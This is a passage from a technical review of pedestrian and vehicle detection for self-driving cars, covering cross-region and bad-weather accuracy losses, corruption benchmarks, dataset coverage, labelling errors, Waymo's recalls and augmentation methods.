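| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

Each column has one test set, so reading down it shows how much accuracy detectors lose when they are trained elsewhere. On the Waymo test set, the detector trained on German data reaches 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on Waymo data.

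That low score came mostly from badly drawn boxes, not missed cars. Wang and colleagues count a car as found only if the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.7, which is a strict test in three dimensions. A box in exactly the right place but 12% too small in every dimension has an IoU of 0.88³, or 0.68, and fails. Seen from above, where height doesn't count, the same box has an IoU of 0.77 and passes. This is why the German detector's score on Waymo is much higher from above, at 45.2%. Wang and colleagues also lowered the required IoU step by step with KITTI as the test set. Once it was below about 0.4, detectors trained on the American datasets did as well as the one trained on KITTI.

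Correcting only the size of each roughly correct box, while keeping its centre and heading, raised AP from 11.9% to 77.1% for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and from 13.1% to 78.2% for the reverse. The detectors had learned the car sizes in their training data. The best-selling car in Germany, where KITTI was recorded, was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while in the United States, where Waymo was recorded, it was the Ford F-Series pickup, at 5 metres or more. Lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from its training data.

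This fault matters less for braking than the scores suggest, but it isn't harmless. If a detector gives a 5.3-metre pickup a correctly centred 4.3-metre box, the pickup's rear bumper is half a metre nearer than the rear of the box. That uses up a quarter of the 2-metre margin in the braking formula of Feifel and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections, all forms of domain adaptation because they use information from the target region. The simplest adds the difference between the two regions' average car sizes to every predicted box. When the detector was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, this raised AP only to 16.2%, and in the reverse direction it lowered AP from 13.1% to 3.9%. Adding the full difference overshoots because the laser points carry some information about size, so the detector's boxes already shift partway towards the new sizes.

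A second method, statistical normalisation, changes the training data. It adds the size difference to every labelled box in the source data, stretches or shrinks the laser points inside to fit, and then trains the detector a little further on the altered scenes. It needs no labels from the target region, only the average vehicle size there, which a vehicle registry could supply. This brought AP to 53.3% from KITTI to Waymo and 48.7% from Waymo to KITTI. Further training on just ten labelled scenes from the target region raised AP more, to 70.9% and 67.0%. All of these scores are still well below those of a detector trained in the target region.

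Car size can't account for all the losses in the table. Lyft collected data in Palo Alto and Waymo in neighbouring Mountain View, yet the detector trained on Lyft's data loses about 21 points on Waymo's. The two companies used different lidars, and sensors differ a great deal. An average car has ten times as many laser points in Waymo's data as in nuScenes. Distance adds to the loss. Between 50 and 70 metres, the German detector's AP on Waymo is 12.0%, and even a detector trained on Waymo reaches only 41.1%. The main analysis covers only cars, and results for pedestrians may differ because people vary less in size between countries than cars do.

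Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, compared nine lidar detectors on six benchmarks that differed in sensor, weather and location. Changing a detector's default box size at test time was crucial for moving between regions and needed no retraining. A similar adjustment failed for Wang and colleagues, so whether it works seems to depend on how the detector produces its boxes. Eskandar also found transformer backbones with local point features more robust than 3D convolutional ones. In the pedestrian tests, however, Swin Transformer did worse than a convolutional backbone, so having a transformer backbone predicts little about how well a detector will generalise.

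Eskandar's weather result is odder. Adding more clear-weather training data improved performance in bad weather more than training on bad-weather data did.

### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

A self-driving taxi seldom changes cities, but it drives in new weather and light every week. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. Without further training, they tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from the European dataset ACDC. ACDC's creators recorded each condition separately and kept only the stretches where it was intense, according to the paper that introduced the dataset (*ACDC*, 2021).

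Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast single-stage design. The others were the two-stage Faster R-CNN and DETR, which is based on a transformer. Mahin and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the detector's AP on clear BDD100K images, and set it to zero if the score rose:

$$\text{Drop}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{AP_{\text{clear}}-AP_{\text{weather}}}{AP_{\text{clear}}}\times 100\right)$$

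YOLO11m was the most accurate of the five. Its results by class, with matches at an IoU of 0.5, were:

| Class | AP in clear daylight | Drop in fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Labelled objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64% | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |
| Car | 83% | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Truck | 63% | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |
| Bus | 62% | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
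| Mean of classes | 68% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 2,908 |

The other four detectors show the same pattern. Their mean scores fell by 50% to 63% at night, by 19% to 35% in rain, by 16% to 24% in snow and by at most 3% in fog.

Nearly all the accuracy lost in detecting people at night comes from missing more of them. YOLO11m detected 55% of labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night, while its precision stayed near 75%. The paper mentions no minimum height or visibility like those used for the "reasonable" subset, so many of the people missed by day and at night may be tiny or mostly hidden.

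Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to poor visibility, illumination and contrast without measuring any of them, but the physics is familiar. Fog scatters light on its way to the camera. The share of an object's contrast that survives over a distance *d* is

$$C(d)=e^{-\beta d}$$

where *β* measures how thick the fog is. With a *β* of 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian keeps 64% of their contrast at 22 metres and 41% at 45 metres, the two braking distances for a slippery road. The faster car therefore has to detect a figure that is both smaller and fainter.

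At night the camera has too little light. Random variation in the light reaching each pixel shrinks more slowly than the light itself, so with a hundredth of the light, the image is ten times as noisy relative to its brightness. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres a second moves 5 centimetres. At a distance of 20 metres, with the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, that movement blurs their image by about 5 pixels.

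Some of the accuracy lost at night is due to information missing from the images, which training cannot recover. The rest is lost because night images look unlike anything in the training data, and different training could reduce this part. Training a detector on ACDC's night images would show how much of the 35% loss comes from each cause, but Mahin and colleagues did not do this.

The study also lacks a clear-weather score from the target cameras. Going from clear BDD100K to rainy ACDC changes the continent, camera and streets as well as the weather, and the drop in accuracy reflects all of these changes. The fog column shows no loss, which is hard to believe for intense real fog. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested a Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds realistic artificial fog to street images without changing anything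 else in them. The detector lost 17% of its AP in the thinnest fog and 49% in the thickest, which had a *β* of 0.02. ACDC's foggy scenes are probably easier than BDD100K's in some other respect, and this masks the loss. If its other scenes are easier too, rain and darkness reduce accuracy more than the table shows. ACDC includes recordings of the same scenes in clear daylight, so drawing boxes on those images would make the missing comparison possible.

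The truck and bus figures are even less reliable. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 8% to 45%. The mean across classes gives those 22 trucks the same weight as 2,000 cars. About 73% of YOLO11m's overall loss at night comes from 79 trucks and buses, out of 2,908 labelled objects. For cars and people alone, the loss is 27%, half the overall figure. In fog, the mean hides the 10% loss on people, partly because the score for just 23 buses rose.

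DETR had the study's largest loss at night, 63%, but this result deserves the least weight. Its mean AP was only 28% even in clear daylight, when the other detectors had between 56% and 68%, so its loss at night is weak evidence of how transformers handle darkness. All five detectors used the same learning rate and number of training passes, which probably suited DETR badly.

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, an average of 80% across the four conditions, which makes it the most robust by that measure. But its mean AP in those conditions was 45%, below YOLO11m's 51%. A car needs the detector that finds more people in the rain, even if that detector loses more of its clear-weather accuracy. Each detector was also trained only once, so the difference between two YOLO versions that lost 53% and 54% at night is not evidence that one is more robust.

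Michaelis and colleagues had earlier compared weather and lighting conditions without changing datasets. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K images and tested it on clear, rainy and snowy ones, then did the same for day and night. The detector lost 1% of its AP in rain, 15% in snow and 28% at night. The Faster R-CNN of Mahin and colleagues lost 19%, 16% and 50% respectively.

The gap in rain arises because many of the images that BDD100K labels as rainy show only a wet road. The gap at night largely closes if trucks and buses are left out, because the newer Faster R-CNN lost 30% on cars and people alone. The two studies used different classes and overlap rules, so such close agreement is partly luck. Still, 30% is a fair estimate of how much accuracy a camera detector trained only on daytime images loses at night on common road users. For rain, the evidence supports only a range of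 losses, from almost none on a wet road to about a quarter of the score for people in a heavy shower.

### Testing with artificial corruption

Nobody can photograph the same traffic at the same instant with and without snow, so researchers use software to add effects such as snow to the test images. Because the scene, camera and labels stay the same, any change in score must come from the added effect.

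Michaelis and colleagues built the standard version for detection. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of three datasets, and the one made from street scenes is called Cityscapes-C. The corruptions cover kinds of noise (such as random speckles), blur (such as a lens out of focus), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage (such as heavy compression). A detector's mean performance under corruption (mPC) is its AP averaged over all 75 combinations, and its relative performance (rPC) is the share of its clean score that it keeps:

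$$mPC=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}AP_{c,s}\qquad rPC=\frac{mPC}{AP_{\text{clean}}}$$

The benchmark is meant to measure how a detector performs on corruptions it was not trained on, so developers may not train on any of the 15 test corruptions. They can use four others for tuning. On Cityscapes-C, Faster R-CNN fell from an AP of 36.4% to an mPC of 12.2%, about a third of its clean score. On a dataset of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60%. Michaelis and colleagues link the difference to the many small objects in street scenes.

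The relative score, rPC, needs the same caution as the robustness index above. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a more powerful backbone, its rPC on COCO, a general photograph dataset, rose from 50% to 57%. Corruption still lowered AP by 17.9 points, compared with 18.1 for the weaker backbone, so rPC rose almost entirely because the stronger version started from a higher AP.

A person looking at the images would also misjudge which corruptions harm detection. Detectors still perform fairly well under fog and brightness changes, which alter nearly every pixel but leave the outlines of objects intact. Impulse noise alters only a few scattered pixels but drastically reduces performance. On PASCAL-C, the version of the benchmark made from simpler everyday photographs, corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to leave more of the performance intact, with a correlation of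 0.45.

Scores on artificially corrupted images are a less certain guide to performance in a real winter. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, a change to the training images raised mPC on Cityscapes-C by 41%, but raised AP on real BDD100K images by only 1% in rain, 3% in snow and 5% at night. The gain on Cityscapes-C correctly predicted an improvement in all three conditions, but not its size.

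In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many segmentation models on the 15 corruptions at medium severity and on real bad weather from ACDC, then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed. All of the models were trained on Cityscapes, the clear-weather street images used in CityPersons. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class and draws no boxes, so the results apply to detectors only by analogy.

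| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow ranks models much as real snow does, though it looks unconvincing to people. Artificial fog predicts performance in real fog poorly, and frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice on the image, predicts it better. The night result is unsurprising because none of the 15 corruptions imitates darkness, and the brightness corruption makes images lighter. Part of the overall correlation of 0.76 may only reflect general model quality, since a better model tends to score higher on every test. To show that the corruptions improve prediction, researchers would have to compare them with clear-weather accuracy as a predictor.

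Later tools make the corruptions more realistic. 3D Common Corruptions, for instance, uses the scene's geometry, so fog can thicken with distance as it does outdoors. This might improve on the 2D corruptions, which are weak for fog.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions overall, but not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and uses the same correlations to justify testing with artificial corruptions instead of making the effort to record bad weather. This is reasonable for a first comparison of models in snow, but poor advice for night driving, where a correlation of 0.27 leaves more than 90% of the variation between models unexplained. Night driving also caused the largest losses in both BDD100K studies. A developer choosing a detector for use after dark needs real night recordings, both to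 compare detectors and to measure how many people the chosen one misses.

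## Dataset coverage and the choice of what to collect

A developer who needs night recordings still has to decide how many, on which roads, in what weather and with which people in view. The operational design domain (ODD) is the natural starting point. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for urban driving data in which developers compare their defined ODD with the conditions their recordings cover, then record what is missing.

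### From an ODD to a list of scenes

Engineers write an ODD for a whole vehicle, and only part of it concerns the detector. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which deals with spotting drones, therefore specifies the ODD first for the system and then for the learned model alone. Its scenarios cover the environment, moving objects, fixed scenery and the attributes of each, such as the sun's position in the sky. For a car's pedestrian detector in a city, the list might look like this:

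| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | daylight, low sun, twilight, lit night, unlit night | 5 |
| Weather | clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | 5 |
| Distance | under 10 m, 10–22 m, 22–45 m, over 45 m | 4 |
| Occlusion | none, up to 35% hidden, 35–65%, over 65% | 4 |
| Road type | residential street, main road, junction, school frontage, car park | 5 |
| Road user | adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, cyclist | 4 |

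The 22- and 45-metre limits are the slippery-road stopping distances from the braking formula, and 35% hidden is the cut-off for the "reasonable" subset.

The levels give 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 combinations, and 500 scenes of each would require a dataset of 4 million. No fleet is likely to encounter 500 scenes of, for example, a mostly hidden wheelchair user in snow outside a school on an unlit night.

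A narrower ODD needs far less data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety argument for a pedestrian emergency brake that works only on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. That leaves one level each of light, weather, road type and occlusion from the table, so four distances and three kinds of pedestrian make 12 combinations. The developers chose ideal conditions so that they could complete the whole argument, but few real journeys would stay within them.

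Developers need labels for the conditions as well as the people to count what a dataset already contains. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) explicitly assumes such labels for its coverage measure. Developers can estimate the light from the recording time and get the road type from a map, but someone has to look at the image to judge how much of a person is hidden behind a van. *Towards Safer Cities* adds the recording vehicle to these conditions, because a detector trained on images from a passenger car may transfer poorly to a vehicle with a different viewpoint.

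### What 25 scenes can cover

Software testers met the same explosion of combinations long ago, and they usually settle for covering every combination of a few factors at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset *D* for combinations of *t* factors as

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where *D^t* is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in the data and *U^t* the set of all valid ones. The example has 303 pairs (*t* = 2): 25 of light and weather, 20 of light and distance, and so on through all 15 pairs of factors.

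Covering every pair of levels from different factors takes at least 25 scenes, because light and weather alone form 25 pairs and each scene shows only one of them. Twenty-five scenes are also enough. The levels of each factor are numbered from 0, and each scene has a different pair of light level *x* and weather level *y*. Its road type is then *x* + *y*, its distance *x* + 2*y*, its occlusion *x* + 3*y* and its road user *x* + 4*y*, each reduced to its remainder after division by 5. If a factor with four levels comes out as 4, any of its levels will do.

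Covering pairs of levels instead of full combinations saves more as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors with five levels each have about 95 trillion full combinations but only 4,750 pairs. Some pairs are impossible, such as low sun in thick fog. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software in simulation, lets engineers rule these out before it generates scenes. In tests, it found situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians.

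Full pairwise coverage still leaves out many three-way combinations. In the 25 scenes above, each combination of light and weather appears exactly once, so it appears with only one kind of road user. If the scene for heavy rain on an unlit night shows an adult, the dataset has no child, wheelchair user or cyclist in those conditions. The 25 scenes contain at most 500 of the 1,809 three-way combinations.

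Testers accept such holes because they expect a few factors to trigger most failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. Detectors may not follow that pattern. An ordinary program fails when certain inputs reach a faulty line of code, whereas a detector's chance of missing someone rises gradually as the image gets worse. If darkness, fog and distance each halve the usable signal, and the detector needs a fifth of it, the detector will find a person under any two of these conditions, which leave a quarter of the signal, but not under all three, which leave an eighth.

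Evidence on driving systems was also thin for a long time. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that researchers had proposed several coverage criteria without measuring how many real faults they found. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* treats pairwise sets as a supplement to other methods such as random sampling. Experts can also choose combinations of three or more factors to cover fully, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes as a way to limit the combinatorial explosion. Covering every combination of light, weather and road user, for instance, takes at least 100 scenes.

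The formula counts a pair as covered even if it appears in only one image, which is hardly enough for training. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) therefore requires a minimum number of examples of each kind of scene. It examined about 120 hours of driving in Boston and about 120 in Singapore, and coverage in both cities fell as the minimum rose. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the developer also states the minimum. Even a high minimum does not guarantee variety, since 500 examples may show the same few people on the same street.

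Lists of factors also leave out how road users move around each other, so two datasets could match on every row of the table above and still differ widely in how often particular interactions occur. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents each scene as a network of road users and counts recurring patterns. One pattern, in which four road users interact at an intersection and one cuts out of its lane, appears in 8.2% of scenes in the Argoverse dataset but 0.3% of scenes in data from the driving simulator CARLA.

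Once a service is running, its logs provide a further check. *Systematic Training and Testing* measures the share of combinations in one dataset, *D_T*, that are missing from another, *D_S*:

$$SDCC^t=\frac{|D_T^t\setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}$$

If a month of driving contains 280 of the 303 pairs and the training data lacks 42 of those, the missing share is 42/280, or 0.15. Developers can then collect data for those 42 pairs before spending money on pairs the cars did not encounter.

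### What the main datasets contain

Public datasets differ far more in the people they show than in their number of images. Hasan and colleagues give these figures, in which CityPersons means its training images:

| Dataset | Source | Images | People per image | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | 42,782 | 0.32 | 1,273 |
| CityPersons | cities in and near Germany | 2,975 | 6.47 | 19,238 |
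| EuroCity Persons | 31 European cities | 21,795 | 9.2 | 201,323 |
| Wider Pedestrian | driving and surveillance cameras | 90,000 | 3.2 | 287,131 |
| CrowdHuman | images from the web | 15,000 | 22.64 | 339,565 |

Of the three driving datasets, Hasan and colleagues describe only EuroCity Persons as covering all seasons and both day and night, but they criticise it for having similar backgrounds and too few people per image.

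A Cascade R-CNN detector trained on Wider Pedestrian and CrowdHuman together had a log-average miss rate of 12.8% on CityPersons, compared with 11.2% after training on CityPersons itself and 36.5% after training on Caltech. Images from the web and surveillance cameras were nearly as useful for training as the target dataset, and much more useful than Caltech, a large set of driving images with few people in it. These results support collecting images of more varied people, even from outside driving.

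The five lidar datasets that Wang and colleagues compared cover only Germany, the United States and Singapore. NVIDIA reports that its newer Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles Dataset contains 1,727 hours of recordings from 25 countries and over 2,500 cities, divided into 310,895 clips of 20 seconds. Every clip has camera and lidar data, and about half also have radar.

Such breadth leaves little data for each place. If the recordings were spread evenly, each city would have under 42 minutes, possibly with none recorded in rain or at night. A developer can't tell from the number of countries whether the data includes a child on a dark street in any of them.

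The share of night data in a dataset depends on how its owner collects the data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used recordings that match the proportions of real driving, with 84% from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. Roads were dry in 70% of the data, wet in 25% and covered with snow or ice in 5%. The study kept these proportions the same in its training and test sets, which suits its aim of measuring how average performance grows with data. However, they are a poor guide to how much data each condition needs, and the study did not examine which conditions were most informative.

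### Why more driving helps rare cases so little

Residential streets made up 8% of those recordings. If light, road surface and road type varied independently, only 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.036%, would show a residential street at night with snow or ice. That is 360 scenes in a million, and most of them would probably not include a child. Winter nights are long, so the true share may be higher, but such scenes would still be rare.

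There are also many kinds of rare scene, and random driving finds new ones more and more slowly. If 1,000 kinds each occur on average once in a million scenes, the first million random scenes will contain about 632 of them, the second million will add about 233, and the third about 86. Most scenes in each new million repeat kinds the dataset already has. Engineers call the rare kinds the long tail because they form a long, low tail on a chart of scene types ordered by frequency.

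A detector needs many examples of a rare scene, and each additional example improves accuracy less than the one before. If we assume that the miss rate on such scenes falls in proportion to *n*^−0.3, where *n* is the number of examples, halving the miss rate takes about ten times as many examples. For a scene that occurs once in a million, going from 100 examples to 1,000 by random collection means recording about another 900 million scenes.

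A high error rate on a rare group barely changes the average score. Suppose a detector misses 20% of wheelchair users, who make up 0.5% of pedestrians, and 2% of other pedestrians. Its overall miss rate is 2.09%. Training that minimises average loss puts little weight on such an error, and a developer who looks only at the average is unlikely to notice it.

### Finding failures in fleet data

A fleet in service meets more rare cases than a recording team could, but nobody can label all of its footage. Developers therefore search it for signs that the detector failed or was unsure. A tracker may lose a pedestrian for three frames and then recover them, or the lidar may return a person-sized cluster of points where the camera detector has no box. A middling confidence score is another sign. Entropy turns a score *p* into a measure of uncertainty:

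$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. A low value of *p* can therefore hide a person whom the detector confidently mistakes for background. Finding that miss requires other evidence, such as lidar data or a later frame.

One failure rarely gives enough data to train on, so engineers search the fleet's logs for similar images. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and the search returns the nearest matches. If wheelchair users appear in one image in 5,000, a random sample of 10,000 images will include about two that show them. Labelling 10,000 search results will yield 2,000 such images if one result in five is correct.

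A thousand times as many examples will not make the detector a thousand times better, because retrieved images resemble the search image and many may show the same person. A fair comparison with random collection requires giving both methods the same labelling budget, training several detectors on each selection, and testing them all on images that neither method chose.

Annotators then draw the boxes, and engineers retrain the detector on the old and new data together. They retest it on retrieved cases to check whether the fix worked, and on a random sample of ordinary driving to check whether anything else got worse. Neither set can include images used in training. The retrieved cases can't be used to estimate the miss rate in service, because they contain far too many rare scenes.

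The benefit of a small, well-chosen batch varies widely. Ten labelled American scenes recovered most of the accuracy that the German-trained lidar detector had lost, whereas Eskandar found that extra clear-weather data helped more in bad weather than bad-weather data did. When the coverage table has an empty cell, the developer should test whether filling it helps before paying for a winter of recording.

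### Groups of pedestrians and errors in labels

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure is an average over all pedestrians, so it can't show whether the cars detect children, people with darker skin and wheelchair users as reliably as everyone else. To find out, evaluators have to label these groups and compare miss rates, and each group poses its own difficulty.

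With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a child 1.1 metres tall measures 110 pixels at 20 metres, compared with 170 for an adult. Comparing detection of children and adults at equal distance shows how much more often the detector misses children, which is what matters for their safety. Comparing them at equal pixel height helps show why. If the gap disappears at equal pixel height, collecting more pictures of children may do little, and a sharper camera or a lower speed would help more.

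Skin tone is harder to study because clothes cover most of the body and annotators have to judge the rest from a small, often dark image. If two skin-tone groups are equal in size and annotators misclassify a fifth of each, a true gap of 5 percentage points in miss rate will appear as 3, which may be indistinguishable from noise in a small sample. A study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless its group labels are reliable. A finding of a difference also needs careful interpretation, since the groups may differ in clothing or lighting.

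The shape of pedestrian labels can cause a benchmark to record a miss even when a detector has found a wheelchair user. If the fixed pedestrian box of Caltech and CityPersons is 0.41 times as wide as it is high, the label for a seated person 1.3 metres high is 0.53 metres wide. Seen from the side, the person and chair may be 1.1 metres long. A tight box around both would then have an intersection over union of 0.48 with the label, just under the 0.5 needed for a match.

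Missing labels have the opposite effect and make a detector look better than it is. For example, a night test set might contain 100 pedestrians, of whom annotators labelled only 80. A detector that finds 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20 has a measured miss rate of 25% and a true miss rate of 35%, although the 5 extra detections are wrongly counted as false positives. Annotators are likely to overlook the same people that a detector finds hard to detect, so the error tends to favour the detector. If the images are used for training, the detector learns from the unlabelled pedestrians to treat faint figures as background.

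Labelling errors affect rare groups most. If annotators wrongly mark one adult in 1,000 as a wheelchair user, a dataset with 100,000 adults and 50 wheelchair users will contain 100 false examples of wheelchair users and only 50 real ones. Checking every label in a small group by hand takes little time, and it may help more than collecting another month of driving data.

### What Waymo's recalls show about the loop

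Waymo's recalls are a public record of failures the company found in its fleet and corrected. The best known concerns school buses, but it provides little evidence about detection. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), field monitoring found a car on 22 September 2025 that slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers traced the fault to an August software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. When a car was stopped or stopping for a bus, the software treated the car as being in the bus's way and moved it off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

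Incidents continued after the update. When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents. Doing so is an aim of the query, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

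NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

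The question suggests that the software's reading of the lights was uncertain, and Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to collect data on light patterns. But no official document has so far identified a detection failure as the cause, so the school-bus recall isn't evidence of whether collecting more images fixes a detector.

Waymo's construction-zone recall is a closer test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again based on Waymo's account, says that cars entered freeway construction zones because the system prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area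 drove between the cones that closed a lane. Cones across a lane look quite different from a sign on a ramp, so a system's success in recognising one kind of closure is weak evidence that it will recognise the other.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the vehicle when it detected a possible one. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the software by 29 June. The recall report does not specify whether engineers retrained a detector or how they tested the update.

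In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the recent encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions. The failure had recurred after two rounds of correction. The public documents don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. Before it considers lifting the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and respond to them.

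## Augmentation and synthetic data

Filling every gap in a dataset by recording more drives is slow, and some scenes, such as a child walking along an icy road at night, cannot safely be staged. Developers therefore also make training images. Augmentation alters images they already have, while synthetic data comes from a simulator or a generative model. Either method can produce thousands of foggy or dark images in an afternoon, but the detector then learns from artificial fog or darkness and has to work in real conditions.

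### Changes that keep the labels true

Augmentation applies a random transformation *T* to each training image and makes the matching change to its labels. The training objective from earlier becomes

$$W_s=\arg\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[L(f_W(T(x)),T(y))\right]$$

The detector now trains on a wider distribution than *P_s*, although every image still starts from a source image. Augmentation works only if *T*(*y*) correctly describes *T*(*x*). In an image 2,048 pixels wide, mirroring moves a box that spans pixels 300 to 341 to pixels 1,707 to 1,748. Brightening an image leaves the box where it was. But if a change makes a pedestrian invisible and their box stays, the detector learns to report a person where none is visible.

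The simplest methods are photometric, and change an image's brightness, contrast or colour. Daytime images darkened in software are a poor substitute for real night images. Darkening scales down the noise along with the brightness, so they have much less noise than real night images. They also lack headlights and their reflections.

*Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested photometric augmentation on Cityscapes-C, a set of street images with 15 artificial corruptions. The augmentation raised a Faster R-CNN detector's mean performance under corruption (mPC) from 15.4% to 16.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from brightness, contrast, fog and frost. Photometric augmentation itself varies brightness and contrast, so part of the test repeated the training. The detector still scored under 3% on the three noise corruptions.

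### AugMix and the blurred box

A model trained on particular distortions tends to memorise them and then fail on others, a problem that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to solve with variety. Their method makes three altered copies of an image, putting each through a chain of one to three random operations such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colours. It averages the copies with random weights *w* and blends the result with the original:

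$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The share *m* is also random and averages one half, so the result rarely differs much from the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations, including brightness and contrast, that overlapped with their test corruptions.

They also added a penalty for inconsistent predictions. For each training image, the model makes predictions *p* for the original and two mixed versions, and the penalty measures how far these are from their average *M*:

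$$JS=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M)$$

The penalty is zero if the model gives all three versions the same "pedestrian" probability, and about 0.14 if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

In image classification, AugMix cut the error rate on corrupted versions of a set of small photographs from 28.4% to 12.4%. Unlike a classifier, however, a detector also has to locate objects. Blending a street image with a copy shifted by 20 pixels gives a distant pedestrian 41 pixels wide a faint duplicate, whose box has an intersection over union of only 0.34 with the label. Lee, Hong and colleagues say such unclear object positions are why AugMix reduces a detector's accuracy on clean images.

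OA-DG protects labelled objects when it alters training images. It divides each image into labelled objects, random boxes and background, and transforms each region separately so that objects stay inside their boxes. It then scores how much each object stands out. Objects with a low score, such as a plainly coloured car, keep more of their original pixels because a strong change could erase the few features that distinguish them. An extra loss trains the detector to represent the original and altered versions of an object similarly, and to represent different background patches differently, since one patch may contain half a car and another only road.

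Lee, Hong and colleagues tested the parts separately. Transforming whole images without blending lowered the clean score from 42.2% to 39.9%. Using separate regions and object-aware blending raised it to 42.7%, and adding the extra loss raised it to 43.4%.

The plain, AugMix, stylised and OA-DG rows below come from the Cityscapes-C comparison in *GIFT*, and the photometric row comes from Lee, Hong and colleagues. All five use Faster R-CNN, and higher scores are better. Stylised training repaints images in the style of other pictures, which changes their textures but keeps their shapes.

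| Training images | Clean score | mPC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.2% | 15.4% |
| Photometric changes | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| Stylised | 36.3% | 17.2% |
| AugMix | 39.5% | 18.1% |
| OA-DG | 43.4% | 21.8% |

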